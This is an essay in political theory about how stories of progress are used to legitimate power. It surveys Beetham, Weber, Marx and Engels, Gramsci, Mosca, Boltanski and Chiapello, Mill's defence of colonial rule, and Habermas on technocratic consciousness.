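# Stories of Progress and the Legitimation of Power

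## What legitimacy, ideology and progress mean

Legitimation means presenting power as rightful. Kings have appealed to God or to ancestry, and elected governments appeal to votes. Many rulers and owners appeal to results by telling progress stories. In a progress story, someone's power makes life better for everyone, and the teller offers that improvement as a reason to accept the power.

The owners of Europe's early factories defended private ownership with a story of progress. They said that if the mills and profits stayed in private hands, owners would invest their earnings, production would grow, a growing population would find work, and buyers would get the goods they wanted. In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) treats this as the usual defence of capitalist property and discusses two others alongside it. Feudal lords claimed to give the peasantry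 law and protection, and officials in state-socialist countries claimed that they were needed to organise production.

A worker in one of those factories could fairly ask whether this was a good reason to accept the owner's power or a way to hide the owner's interest in keeping it. It might be both, because an owner can gain from an arrangement and still be right that everyone else gains too. This is a large part of why these stories are hard to judge.

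### Power, authority and interest

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Beetham narrows this to power over other people, which one side exercises at the expense of the other's freedom. He excludes persuasion, because it needs the other person's agreement, and rewards that the other person can easily refuse. One person has power over another when they can hurt them, exploit their ignorance, or cut off something they need. So ownership can be power even when the owner never threatens anyone, as when a peasant with no other land to farm already knows what the landlord could do.

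Authority is a right to command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates effective authority, which claims this right and gets enough acquiescence to govern, from legitimate authority, which really has it. Weber also distinguished authority from power. A bank whose dominant position lets it dictate terms to other banks has power over them, but it has authority only if it can also give them orders and expect obedience. A company may therefore shape the lives of many people who owe it no obedience, and it may still want them to accept its position.

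An interest is whatever benefits a person or group, whether or not they recognise it. A particular interest benefits one group, and the general interest benefits everyone affected. Beetham argues that when the powerful define the general interest on behalf of everybody else, only their own integrity stops them from ruling for their own benefit, and "even integrity is no guarantee against self-deception or ignorance".

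### Belief and justification

Weber treated legitimacy as a matter of what people believe. He argued that people obey out of habit, affection and personal advantage, but that even together these motives are an unreliable basis for rule, so every system of authority also tries to cultivate the belief that it is legitimate. He classified these systems by the basis on which they claim legitimacy: the legality of their rules, the sanctity of tradition, or the exceptional qualities of a leader, which he called charisma. Whether people hold this belief is a question of fact, so a historian can establish, without approving of a tyrant, that his subjects regarded him as their rightful ruler. Obedience does not prove that they did, since, as Weber noted, people also submit out of opportunism or because they have no acceptable alternative.

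Philosophers mostly mean something else by legitimacy: that a power really is rightful by some standard they are prepared to defend, though they defend different standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one, Joseph Raz's service conception, that comes close to the logic of a progress story. On this view, an authority is normally justified if the people under it would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. This is more demanding than most progress stories because it applies to each person under the authority, so a benefit to society on average would not be enough.

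A ruler can have either of the two kinds of legitimacy without the other. People may revere a ruler who exploits them, or despise one who governs well. Belief still has some moral weight, since a state needs less violence to govern people who accept it. But the factory worker can't determine whether the owner's story is true from the fact that people believe it.

Beetham calls the influence of Weber's definition "an almost unqualified disaster", mainly because of what later social scientists made of it. The political scientist S. M. Lipset defined a system's legitimacy as its capacity to produce and maintain the belief that its institutions are the most appropriate ones. This definition implies that the powerful manufacture legitimacy, and that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor. Beetham concedes that this may caricature Weber,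 who did examine people's grounds for belief. He still objects that a power is legitimate because it "can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, not because people believe it is legitimate.

His example is the British electoral system. Voters still believed that elections should represent them, but the rules produced results that were further and further from the votes cast. In his view, legitimacy was already declining before anyone publicly complained, and a survey asking people whether they thought the system was legitimate could have missed it. The observer here judges power, as a philosopher does, but by the standards of the society in question.

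A problem with this middle position is that the power being judged may have partly shaped the society's standards, and even the facts that seem to support them. Beetham acknowledges this, pointing out that societies that kept women out of public life raised girls for the home and then cited the result as evidence of women's nature.

### Where a progress story fits

For Beetham, power is legitimate to the extent that it meets three conditions:

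1. Its holders acquired it and use it according to established rules.
2. Beliefs that the dominant and the subordinate share can justify those rules.
3. The subordinate have expressed consent to the relationship through their actions.

A coup fails the first condition, and Beetham reserves the word "illegitimacy" for this kind of breach. Failing the second produces what he calls a legitimacy deficit, as when a hereditary monarchy outlives the belief in noble birth. The third condition requires an act that the society recognises as consent, such as swearing an oath, signing a contract or voting. The act counts even if done out of self-interest, because it creates a commitment and others can see it. Silence doesn't count, since coercion can produce it.

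A progress story is an attempt to meet the second condition, particularly the requirement for a shared belief that the arrangement serves a common interest. The condition also requires shared beliefs about where authority comes from and what qualities its holders should have. Owners often do talk about their qualities, such as enterprise or foresight. But as Beetham observes, superior qualities can only explain why one person rather than another holds a position, not why the position should exist. Such qualities may be enough to give the powerful an easy conscience, but the people under them need to hear how they benefit from the arrangement.

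A progress story therefore can't repair a failure on the other two conditions. A usurper who brings prosperity is still a usurper, and people don't consent to a government just by growing richer under it. Writers who tell progress stories sometimes treat good results as if they met all three conditions.

Beetham thinks a powerful group's claim to serve the common interest is "rarely an empty one", because once a group controls something everybody needs, the general interest can only be met on terms that suit that group. In his view, sceptics who assume the claim is usually a fraud set up a false choice between general and particular interests. His example comes from William Hinton's account of the village of Fanshen during the Chinese revolution, where peasants said they would starve if the landlords did not rent them land. Given who held the land, they were right. Yet the landlords also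 lived off the peasants' labour, and somebody else could have held the land. A progress story can likewise be true within an arrangement and still leave open whether anyone needs that arrangement, which is what much of the argument over such stories is about.

The same claim can also gain or lose credibility over time. Beetham writes that in the early factories, the promised benefits appeared only in the economy as a whole, while owners could pay less than a living wage and dismiss workers at will. Capitalism gained some legitimacy later, when organised workers won a share of the profits and the state guaranteed subsistence to the unemployed. In the Soviet Union, rapid industrialisation seemed at first to support the planners' claims, but chronic shortages of consumer goods gradually made them less credible.

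### Ideology, neutral and critical

The French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy, who is usually credited with coining the word "ideology", used it to name a science of ideas, which he hoped would stop people from seeing what they wanted to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) traces how the word came to mean the kind of distorted thinking that this science was supposed to correct. Napoleon attacked Destutt de Tracy's circle for trying to rebuild society by reason alone. Marx and Engels held that the ruling ideas of every age are those of its ruling class, and later critics took from them the sense of ideology as ideas that prop up domination.

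The word "ideology" still has both a neutral and a critical sense. Buchanan and Levinson (2024), in *Theories of Ideology*, distinguish a descriptive use, which helps explain how people behave and why social orders last, from an evaluative use, which is nearly always an accusation. In the neutral sense, an ideology is a set of ideas and practices with social causes that supports or challenges a social order. The factory owner's story and the socialist story that workers told against it are both ideology in this sense, whether or not either is true.

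In its critical sense, "ideology" also implies that a belief is flawed, and a critic who uses the word this way must explain the flaw. Buchanan and Levinson adopt the philosopher Raymond Geuss's division of such criticism into epistemic, functional and genetic kinds. An epistemic critic faults how people form or spread the belief. A functional critic objects to the belief's effects, above all its support for an unjust order. A genetic critic argues that people would have conclusive reason to drop the belief if they understood where it came from.

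Functional criticism is weak against a progress story because it assumes that the order is unjust, which is often what the two sides disagree about. Genetic criticism also needs care, because an interested party can tell the truth. Ideology critique, in the sense used here, must show both that the ideas are flawed and that their social origin or role explains the flaw. The ideas might, for instance, present a particular interest as general or something avoidable as necessary, or survive only because believers don't know why they believe them.

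### What a story adds to an argument

Stated as a bare argument, the factory owner's case is that private profit raises investment, investment raises output and employment, everyone gains from both, and so everyone should accept private profit. When the steps are laid out like this, a reader can object to each one.

A narrative is a sequence of events with agents, causes, an outcome and a lesson. Told as a narrative, the owner's case has a main character who builds something, a poor "before" and a prosperous "after". A listener told that the mill opened and the town then grew infers that the mill caused the growth, so the order of events partly substitutes for evidence. Making the owner the agent also moves the engineers, the workforce and the public roads into the background. Theories of progress on the largest scale have the same form. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of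 Philosophy entry on progress describes each theorist as offering a "causal story" within a history of all humanity.

Whoever tells a story of progress also decides where it stops. In *On the Successive Advances of the Human Mind*, a discourse given at the Sorbonne in December 1750, Turgot compared the upheavals of history to a storm at sea and described what follows once it passes: "the evils inseparable from revolutions disappear, the good remains". In 1940 the German critic Walter Benjamin wrote of a storm that was still blowing, and said, "This storm is what we call progress." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* quotes his description of an angel whom the wind drives backwards into the future while wreckage piles up in front of him.

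### The modern idea of progress

Turgot's discourse belongs to the early history of the idea of progress, which the historian J. B. Bury, in *The Idea of Progress*, describes as the belief that civilisation "has moved, is moving, and will move in a desirable direction". Greek writers knew that people had risen from a savage state, but on Bury's account they did not expect the improvement to go on indefinitely. He finds that the obstacles to that expectation began to give way only in the sixteenth century.

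Turgot, who later served as a minister to Louis XVI, thought that knowledge accumulates because language and writing let each generation pass on what it has learned. He did not think that the people who move history forward are good. In his account, self-interest, ambition and vainglory cause great bloodshed, yet manners soften and nations draw closer together. He thought that even conquest helps, because large states push war out to their frontiers. Conquerors could use this argument to justify themselves, but from the start the idea of progress could also be used against rulers. Turgot blamed despots for holding knowledge back, and he thought that the Chinese emperors had kept the sciences mediocre by regulating them so carefully.

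In the work reprinted as *Condorcet's Progress of the Human Mind*, the Marquis de Condorcet followed Turgot in arguing that scientific discovery and political freedom strengthen each other over the long run, and that a period of decline can be part of a longer improvement. He wrote the work as a fugitive, after the French revolutionary government ordered his arrest in October 1793.

In the nineteenth century, Auguste Comte made progress a law. He held that the human mind must pass through a theological and a metaphysical stage before it reaches a scientific one, and that societies change along with it. *Modernity and the Idea of Progress* quotes a description of him as a "partisan of order as well as progress". The pairing matters because, if history follows a law, people who claim to know the law can also claim to be the right people to direct society. Beetham finds the same reasoning in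 Marxism-Leninism, where knowledge of the necessary course of history entitled some people to decide for the rest.

*The Idea of Progress in the Nineteenth Century* describes how progress changed from an idea held by intellectuals into a popular ideology. The historian Reinhart Koselleck, cited in *Modernity and the Idea of Progress*, argued that belief in progress matched a new everyday experience of changing technology and institutions. People believed in progress partly because they could see it happening, so its popularity was not simply the result of propaganda. In 1920 Bury remarked that hardly any political programme seemed tenable unless it claimed to agree with progress, and his examples ranged from the friends of liberty to defenders of war and the Bolsheviks. Critics of empire have since added the "civilising mission", by which European powers presented colonial rule as a benefit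 to peoples they called backward.

### Sacrifice now, benefit later

Stories of progress are well suited to legitimating power because they can justify a present sacrifice by a future benefit. A feudal lord who promised protection had to provide it that year, and the peasants could see whether he had. Weber's charismatic leader is also likely to lose his authority if his leadership keeps failing to benefit his followers. Someone who tells a progress story can ask for more time. Present hardship then seems necessary for the improvement, though people might otherwise have taken it as evidence against those in power.

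The benefit may even go to people other than those who make the sacrifices. Bury thought the idea of progress implied a promise that general happiness will one day "justify the whole process of civilisation", and that a new duty to unborn generations followed from it. He noted that governments constantly appealed to this duty in the First World War, much as the Crusades had drawn on hopes of the next world.

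A promise of later benefits can still be honest. Anyone who plants an orchard or pays for a school gives up something now for a return later, and some societies have grown much richer by doing this on a large scale. But the delay weakens the ordinary check on such promises, which for Beetham is the experience of the people who live under the power. Bury thought that nobody could prove or disprove the progress of humanity as a whole, and he called belief in it an act of faith. The factory owner's story is much narrower, since it concerns particular owners, their investments and the wages of people who can be asked what they earn.

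Testing a story of this size starts with splitting it into separate claims, since it may be right about the growth and wrong about the owner's part in it. The next questions are whether the power caused the progress, and then whether the public gains. The origin of the belief comes after those, because a suspicious origin can't show that a claim is false, though it can help explain an error that other evidence has exposed. The last questions are whether people believe the story and whether telling it makes them more willing to accept the power. These are about legitimacy as belief, and a false story may be as widely believed, and win as much acceptance for the power, as a true one.

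## How one group's interest comes to be told as everyone's

A cotton mill owner who wants to keep his profits usually says that the mill brings work to the town and cheap cloth to everybody, and he may well believe it. Writers on ideology have explained this step from "good for me" to "good for all" in several ways. Their explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about whether the owner is sincere, whether his workers benefit, and whom he is mainly trying to convince.

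### A rising class needs allies

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote *The German Ideology* in 1845 and 1846 as a polemic against German philosophers who, as they saw it, thought that ideas drive history. They argue that historians should ask who produces the ideas. The class that controls material production also controls "the means of mental production", such as printing presses and schools, so its ideas reach people who have no such means. The ideas also reflect the rulers' situation. Where the crown, the aristocracy and the bourgeoisie (the owners of capital) are fighting for power and have to share it, the separation of powers becomes the leading doctrine, and people call it an "eternal law".

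Marx and Engels explain separately why a ruling class's ideas circulate and why those ideas are about the general interest. For the second, they look at how a class comes to power. A class that wants to displace the existing rulers must present its interest as the common interest of all members of society, "merely in order to carry through its aim". They don't say why, but it probably needs help, and few people will risk much for somebody else's profits. So the new class claims to speak for the whole of society against the one class that rules it. Its ideas also become more abstract. Aristocrats had praised honour and loyalty, while the bourgeoisie talked about freedom and equality, which anyone can claim.

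Marx and Engels say the new class can claim to represent everyone's interest because, at first, the claim is largely true. The old order has held the class back, so it has not yet developed a particular interest of its own, and what it wants really is close to what the other non-ruling classes want. Marx wrote in the margin that the illusion of common interests is true "in the beginning". People who cite the argument often leave this part out and conclude that the claim is a trick.

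The French Revolution, their example, fits this fairly well. In August 1789 the National Assembly attacked the privileges of the nobility, and merchants, lawyers and peasants all had reasons to be pleased. Less than two years later, after Paris carpenters had campaigned for higher pay, the Assembly banned associations of workers and of employers. Isaac Le Chapelier, who proposed the law, told the deputies that there was now only the particular interest of each individual and the general interest. Carpenters, who could no longer bargain together, had good reason to doubt that this general interest included theirs.

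Marx and Engels think that each new class rules on a broader basis than the last and later faces sharper opposition. They also think that its victory helps members of other classes only by letting some of them rise into the ruling class, as some French workers did when they became bourgeois. This seems too narrow, because French peasants who stopped paying feudal dues were better off even if they remained peasants.

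Another difficulty is that Marx and Engels's theory also applies to the class they supported. They expected the pretence of a general interest to end when class rule ended, and the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács later identified the long-term interests of the working class with those of humanity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lukács may have been right, but under Marx and Engels's theory the spokesmen of any rising class would make the same claim, so a socialist progress story needs the same testing as a capitalist one.

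Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Within the ruling class, Marx and Engels distinguish the people who run things from the "conceptive ideologists", who make a living by perfecting the class's illusions about itself. The two groups may quarrel, but they stop when the class is in danger. In an 1893 letter, Engels used the phrase "false consciousness" for the thinker's own mistake of believing that his ideas grew out of earlier ideas and not seeing how his material circumstances shaped them.

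### Leadership has a price

Antonio Gramsci wanted to know how a ruling class keeps the support of other groups. He led the Italian Communist Party until the Fascist authorities arrested him in 1926, and he wrote his notebooks in prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* explains his term "hegemony" as a process of "intellectual and moral leadership" that embeds a ruling class across society. Hegemony rests on consent as well as force, and the ruling class gains part of that consent by making real concessions.

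Gramsci, in *Selections from Prison Notebooks*, describes how a group reaches this position. At first a tradesman feels he should stand by other tradesmen, but not by manufacturers. Later, the members of a whole class recognise a shared economic interest and demand legal equality with the rulers, without trying to change the basic structure of society. The class can lead only once it sees that its interests "can and must become the interests of other subordinate groups too". Its members then think of their own growth, and present it to others, as "the motor force of a universal expansion", as happens on a small scale in the mill owner's story.

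The leading group needs more than words to get its interest accepted as everyone's. It has to take account of what the groups under it want and give up some of its immediate economic advantage. Gramsci describes political life as a series of unstable compromises in which the dominant group's interests prevail, "but only up to a certain point". The concessions "cannot touch the essential", by which he means the group's decisive role in the economy. A mill owner might accept a ten-hour day and pay into a sickness fund, but he would not let the weavers decide where to invest the profits.

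Gramsci had an example in his own country of a class that would not make concessions. During Italy's unification in the nineteenth century, the moderates of Piedmont refused even to hint at land reform. They waited for the Piedmontese monarchy to extend its rule over the peninsula, and regional plebiscites then approved the result. In 1926 Gramsci and his colleague Palmiro Togliatti argued that the new state lacked a substantial popular base.

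He also noticed that people will bear a great deal if they think it is unavoidable. Officers from the front had described soldiers who would go without food for days when they could see that supplies could not get through, but would mutiny over a single meal missed through somebody's neglect. A ruler who asks for sacrifice in the name of progress also depends on people believing that the hardship is unavoidable. If they come to think otherwise, the promise of later benefits may not be enough.

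Gramsci objected to Marxists who thought criticism meant exposing swindles and "prying into the pockets of public figures". He pointed out that anyone who explains an opponent's views by self-interest should be ready to explain their own side's views the same way. He thought that political leaders often deceive themselves, and that the demagogue is "the first victim of his own demagogy".

The weak point in this account is "the essential", because it can be defined after the event. If the owners give something up and stay in charge, a follower of Gramsci can always say that it was never essential. Testing the theory requires naming the essential beforehand. If it is control of investment, for example, and the owners hand that to the workers and still lead, then the theory is wrong about them.

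### The fortunate want to deserve it

Weber thought the powerful would want a justification even if they needed nothing from other people. In his work on the world religions, he observed that fortunate people are seldom content just to be fortunate. They want to believe that they have a right to their good fortune, that they deserve it more than others do, and that the less fortunate are also getting what they deserve.

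Weber called the religious answer to this need the "theodicy of good fortune". A theodicy normally explains why a just God allows suffering, but this one explains why some people do so well. Good fortune here includes power, wealth, honour and pleasure. The belief is harsh on everyone else. Weber described early religious communities that took people's lasting illness or misfortune as a sign that they had angered a god, and kept them away from the sacrificial feasts.

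He thought that religious doctrines take their character mainly from religious sources, though social interests have an obvious and sometimes decisive influence on them.

A progress story can justify wealth without a god. The owner believes he has prospered because he has done good, and he treats his wealth as proof of what he has given to others. Weber found that people with secure power and honour tend to take pride in what they are, often in their ancestry, whereas people lower down take pride in a task or a mission. Tellers of progress stories are often powerful, yet they talk about a mission, perhaps because many of them, like the early factory owners, were newly rich and had no ancestry to boast about.

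The story may also be right that a group benefits others but wrong that the group deserves its position. A man who inherits a well-run mill may be very useful to the town without having done anything to earn his position.

### A principle for rulers and ruled

The Italian political scientist Gaetano Mosca believed that a minority rules in every society. In *On the Ruling Class*, Mosca (1939) observes that every governing class tends to rest its power on "some universal moral principle", which he called the political formula. The divine right of kings and the will of the people are both political formulas, and Mosca thought neither describes the facts. He doubted that even a liberal suffrage ordinarily produces a government that expresses the will of the majority.

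Mosca still denied that political formulas are "mere quackeries" for tricking the masses into obedience. He held that they answer a real human need, because people want to govern, and to know that they are governed, on the basis of a moral principle and not just superior force. Weber's fortunate man wants this moral basis for himself, but Mosca thought the people at the bottom want it too, which helps explain why a ruling class can find a willing audience without setting out to deceive anyone.

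James Meisel, cited in Leoni (2021), reads him less generously. For Meisel, the minority invents the formula because the masses need "to be deceived". On this reading, the deception does little damage because the minority really is superior and people are right to obey it, though for the wrong reason.

Mosca himself attacked one such formula. Some writers of his day used Darwin to argue that the upper classes stood at a higher stage of evolution. Mosca replied that if the ability to rule were inherited, each generation of rulers would be better at it than the last, and no ruling class would ever fall. He also pointed to the French nobility, who had been credited with a special talent for command. When the armies of the Republic and Napoleon had to find officers elsewhere, they found excellent ones among the bourgeoisie and the workers.

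In his view, ruling classes last as long as they perform services their society needs. The Venetian nobles declined when they stopped commanding the galleys and spending most of their lives trading and fighting at sea. A class may therefore lose its power even if it keeps its formula.

Most of Mosca's examples of political formulas concern where authority comes from, such as the claim that God chose the king, which nobody can check. A progress story is a riskier formula to use because it makes claims about results, which people can check. Anyone in a mill town, for example, can find out what the mill pays.

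### Learning from the critics

Powerful people do much of their talking to one another. In a 1976 study, the French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Luc Boltanski argued that the main function of a dominant ideology is the "logical and moral integration of the dominant class". *Reflections on Ideology* (Susen, 2014) explains their idea of "neutral places", where people from different parts of the elite meet and exchange views about the future. The mixed company and formal rules of discussion make the results look objective. Disagreements among the participants even help, because an outlook that tolerates some dissent looks less like a party line.

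In *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999), Boltanski and Ève Chiapello later asked how such an outlook changes. They start from the premise that capitalism, which they define by the endless accumulation of capital, gives most people no good reason to commit themselves to it. Because firms need more than grudging obedience, especially from managers, they have to offer people an exciting life, some security, and a sense that their work serves the common good. Boltanski and Chiapello call this set of reasons the "spirit" of capitalism and argue that much of it comes from capitalism's opponents.

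Boltanski and Chiapello distinguish two kinds of criticism. Social critique attacks poverty, inequality and exploitation. Artistic critique, which they trace to the bohemian life of nineteenth-century artists, attacks capitalism for making people's lives regimented and inauthentic. Both were prominent in France in May 1968. They argue that employers responded first to the social critique, with higher wages and more security. When this proved expensive and did not restore order, employers turned to the artistic critique and offered autonomy, flexible hours and work in small teams.

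Boltanski and Chiapello compared French management books from the 1960s and the 1990s to show the change. The earlier authors wanted to free managers from the old family firm and offered them careers in large, rational organisations. The later authors attacked those organisations as rigid and praised networks, projects and creativity, in language that would have suited the protesters of 1968.

The concession did give many people more freedom at work. But in return some lost the job security that earlier critics had won, and trade unions, whose strength lay in large and stable workplaces, found it hard to respond. The critics had changed how capitalist accumulation was justified, but they had not ended it.

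Management books are good evidence of what managers were reading, but weaker evidence of what happened on the factory floor or why. Computers and foreign competition also gave firms reasons to become more flexible, and firms might have done so even if nobody had complained about regimentation.

### Colonial rule as improvement

European empires are a hard test for all these accounts because the rulers came from outside and usually arrived by force. John Stuart Mill, best known as a defender of liberty, also gave one of the clearest defences of this kind of rule. He worked from 1823 to 1858 for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

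In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He limits this principle to people who can improve through free and equal discussion. He excludes children, and also "backward" societies, which he compares to children. He concludes that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if the despot aims to improve them and succeeds.

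Under Mill's condition, a despot who means well but fails to improve his subjects has no defence. But Mill has already classed the subjects as people who cannot yet learn from discussion, so their objections carry little weight, and the rulers or their countrymen judge whether the improvement has happened.

Mill saw part of the danger in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he warned that a nation which governs another directly is likely to treat it as a place to make money. He thought European settlers were especially likely to abuse their power. His remedy was a body of trained administrators, roughly like the one he had belonged to.

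He had also written a literal progress story. When Parliament was considering whether to end the Company's rule after the Indian rebellion of 1857, Mill drafted the Company's defence, including a memorandum on the "improvements" in Indian administration over the previous thirty years. The defence, written for an audience in London, failed, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown.

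In July 1885 the French politician Jules Ferry defended the civilising mission in the Chamber of Deputies, saying that the superior races had a duty to civilise the inferior ones. In the same speech he openly stated the interest of French industry, which he said needed colonies as export markets. Georges Clemenceau replied that he had been suspicious of talk of superior and inferior races ever since German scholars claimed to have proved that France was bound to lose the war of 1870 because the French were an inferior race.

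In *Progress Traps and the Struggle for the Future*, an essay for the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, Herko connects the civilising mission to a change in the idea of utopia, following Koselleck. For Thomas More in 1516, utopia was a distant island. It later became a point in the future, and colonisers could then portray present misery as the way to get there. Herko's examples include Algeria, where France promised modernisation while its forces carried out massacres, and the Congo Free State, whose ruler promised to suppress the slave trade but built a system of forced labour. The essay is openly partisan and treats each case in a line or two, but historians have documented the forced labour in the Congo at length.

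Marx and Engels's account only partly fits these cases. The colonisers presented their interest as universal, but they were not a rising class within the societies they conquered, so their interests were less likely to coincide with everyone else's, even at the start. Gramsci's account helps to show what colonial rule lacked. The historian Ranajit Guha argued in *Dominance without Hegemony* (1997) that British rule in India relied more on coercion than on persuasion and never achieved real leadership over Indian society. Ferry's talk of superior races is close to the evolutionary formula that Mosca criticised.

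The justification also changed under criticism, much as Boltanski and Chiapello would expect. After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations called the well-being and development of certain colonised peoples "a sacred trust of civilisation" and required the powers governing them to report to the League every year. After strikes and riots in Britain's Caribbean colonies in the 1930s, Parliament passed an act in 1940 to fund development and welfare across the empire. Britain was now paying for the improvements it had long claimed to be making, but it still decided who governed the colonies.

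### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts can be compared on sincerity, concessions and audience.

| Account | Does the teller believe it? | Do other groups get concessions? | Who is the main audience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and Engels | Usually, above all the class's professional thinkers | Interests overlap at first, then diverge after the victory | Possible allies among the other non-ruling classes |
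| Gramsci | Often, through self-deception | Yes, repeatedly, but never control of the economy | The groups that the class wants to lead |
| Weber | Yes | The theory doesn't require any | The fortunate themselves |
| Mosca | Often, since rulers also want a moral principle | The rulers must provide useful services | Both rulers and ruled |
| Boltanski and Chiapello | Enough to motivate managers | Yes, in answer to particular criticisms, sometimes at the cost of earlier gains | People whose commitment firms need, especially managers |

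More than one row can apply to the same person. A mill owner may want allies against the landed aristocracy when he speaks in Parliament and a clear conscience at home.

Private papers are usually the best evidence of whether someone was sincere. King Leopold II of Belgium, who owned the Congo Free State, spoke in public about opening Africa to civilisation, but in 1877 he wrote to his ambassador in London that he did not want to miss the chance of a slice of "this magnificent African cake". Some progress stories are simply lies, and none of the five accounts is needed to explain this one. Mill seems more sincere, because he was still defending much the same kind of rule in print in 1861, when the Company no longer employed him.

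The timing of concessions can also indicate the rulers' motives. If concessions come before anyone protests, the rulers may have shared the interest from the start. If they come just after a strike or a riot, as in the Caribbean, the rulers were more likely making them to keep their position. The audience is often the easiest thing to establish, because a historian can look at where the story appeared and in what language. Leopold told his to geographers, diplomats and the American government, who recognised his claim to the Congo.

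## When growth and technical necessity do the justifying

A mill owner who wants to run his machines all night can say that the extra cloth and wages will be good for the town. Or he can say that such expensive machinery doesn't pay if it stands idle, and that the mills in the next valley already work nights. In the second case he doesn't mention anybody's interest, including his own, so the decision seems to come from the machines and the market rather than from him.

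Politicians tell the same kind of story when they say that growth or technology leaves them no choice. They still promise an improvement for everyone, but only by assuming that growth brings it, so that whatever growth requires needs no further defence. This story is harder to argue with than one of shared interest. A weaver can test a claim of shared interest by comparing her wages with the owner's profits, but if she is told that the steam engine makes a change necessary, she has no one to bargain with.

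Some people have thought that politics really works this way. In 1961 the West German sociologist Helmut Schelsky argued that the problems of a modern state increasingly have technically correct solutions, which leave politicians little to decide and voters even less. The English edition of Honneth's *The Critique of Power* describes this "technocracy thesis" as largely conservative and hotly debated in the 1960s. If Schelsky was right, the story of necessity is true. His critics on the left agreed that people were coming to think like this but disagreed about what was wrong with it.

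### From mastering nature to mastering people

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists influenced by Marx. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they wrote in American exile after fleeing the Nazis and published in 1947, they ask why a civilisation with so much science had sunk into barbarism. Francis Bacon had hoped that knowledge would make humanity the master of nature. Horkheimer and Adorno think that this mastery extends to people. People who want to control nature learn to see it as material to measure and use. They also have to control themselves, putting off what they want now for the sake of a plan. Large projects need many workers, so some people end up commanding others and come to see them as material too.

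Horkheimer and Adorno illustrate this with Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He can enjoy the song but can't move, while the crew keep rowing and hear nothing. In their reading, this is an early picture of a master and his labourers, both of whom give something up.

The argument is poor evidence because it ranges from Homer to Hollywood and it is hard to think of a discovery that would count against it. Scambler's *A Brief Intro to Habermas' Critical Theory* traces the argument's pessimism to Weber, who described a modern world ruled by the efficient choice of means to ends.

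Their chapter on films and radio is more useful because it deals with a particular excuse. Media executives said that the technology and an audience of millions required their products to be all alike. Horkheimer and Adorno replied that technology had power over society because the companies with the most economic power controlled it. They compared the telephone, which lets both people speak, with radio, which turns everybody into a listener. But before the First World War, thousands of American amateurs had used radio to talk to one another. Somebody had to ration the wavelengths because too many transmitters drown each other out, but that technical limit didn't determine who would get them.

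### Whether machines take sides

Herbert Marcuse, a colleague of Horkheimer and Adorno who stayed in the United States, observes in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that the defence economy makes life easier for more people while keeping them in danger of war. Under these conditions, he writes, newspapers and broadcasters can easily pass off particular interests as "those of all sensible men".

Marcuse also made the stronger claim that ruling interests shape the design of technology itself, so that a capitalist society builds technology that helps to keep it capitalist. Most people assume instead that a machine would serve any owner equally well. As Oraldi (2023) explains in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, Marcuse thought that a radically different technology was both possible and desirable. In *Marcuse & Habermas on New Science* (1976), Ben Agger defended him against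 the charge of romanticism by arguing that Marcuse was no more utopian than Marx.

The historian David Noble later found a case that shows what Marcuse may have had in mind. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate machine tools. In one, a skilled machinist made a part once while the machine recorded his movements. In the other, called numerical control, engineers wrote the instructions in an office. Industry chose numerical control. Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers wanted it largely because it took control away from the shop floor. The US Air Force, which paid for much of the development, also needed aircraft parts so complex in shape that a machinist could hardly have made the first one by hand.

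In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, Feenberg agrees with Marcuse that we can't understand technology apart from the society that uses it. But he objects to calling technology "ideological", because the word might suggest that science and machines are only excuses, which blurs the difference between an excuse and something that works. A milling machine, for example, cuts metal regardless of who benefits from the way it works.

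### Work and interaction

Jürgen Habermas, Adorno's former assistant, replied to Marcuse in 1968 with the essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*. He thought technology belongs to the human species and not to any one class. In Oraldi's summary, tools extend what the body already does, as a hammer adds to the strength of an arm and eyeglasses improve sight. Every technology is a means of controlling something, so Habermas saw no prospect of a gentler kind that would free people from domination, and he concluded that domination must have another cause.

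He found it by dividing human activity into work and interaction. He defined work as any action that uses means to reach a goal. It follows technical rules, and people learn that they have broken one when the action fails. Interaction is what people do together under norms that they all understand and hold each other to. If someone breaks a norm, the action may still succeed, but other people have grounds to complain.

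Each activity raises a different kind of question. In the lecture *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, Habermas (1968) calls a question technical if it is about the best means to a given goal, and practical if it is about which norms people should accept for their life together. How thick to build a dam is a technical question, while whether to flood a valley where people live is a practical one. An engineer can predict how deep the water will be, but engineering can't determine whether the valley should be flooded.

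Habermas thought that two changes since the late nineteenth century had made practical questions look technical. Governments had taken on keeping the economy stable, so politics became a matter of preventing breakdowns. Industry and the state had also organised scientific research so thoroughly that growth came to depend on it, and scientific progress began to look as if it set its own direction. He insisted that social interests still determined the direction and pace of technical progress, but that people stopped noticing because those interests now coincided with keeping the whole system going. Voters were left only to choose between rival teams of managers.

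Habermas called this outlook technocratic consciousness, and he thought it was in one way "less ideological" than older beliefs. The defenders of early capitalism had promised fair exchange between free people, and a critic could compare that promise with conditions in a factory. Technocrats don't describe a good life, so nobody can accuse them of failing to provide it. People get higher pay and shorter hours, and give up their say in the decisions that shape their lives. Habermas considered this a weak basis for loyalty because it gives people no positive reason to value the system.

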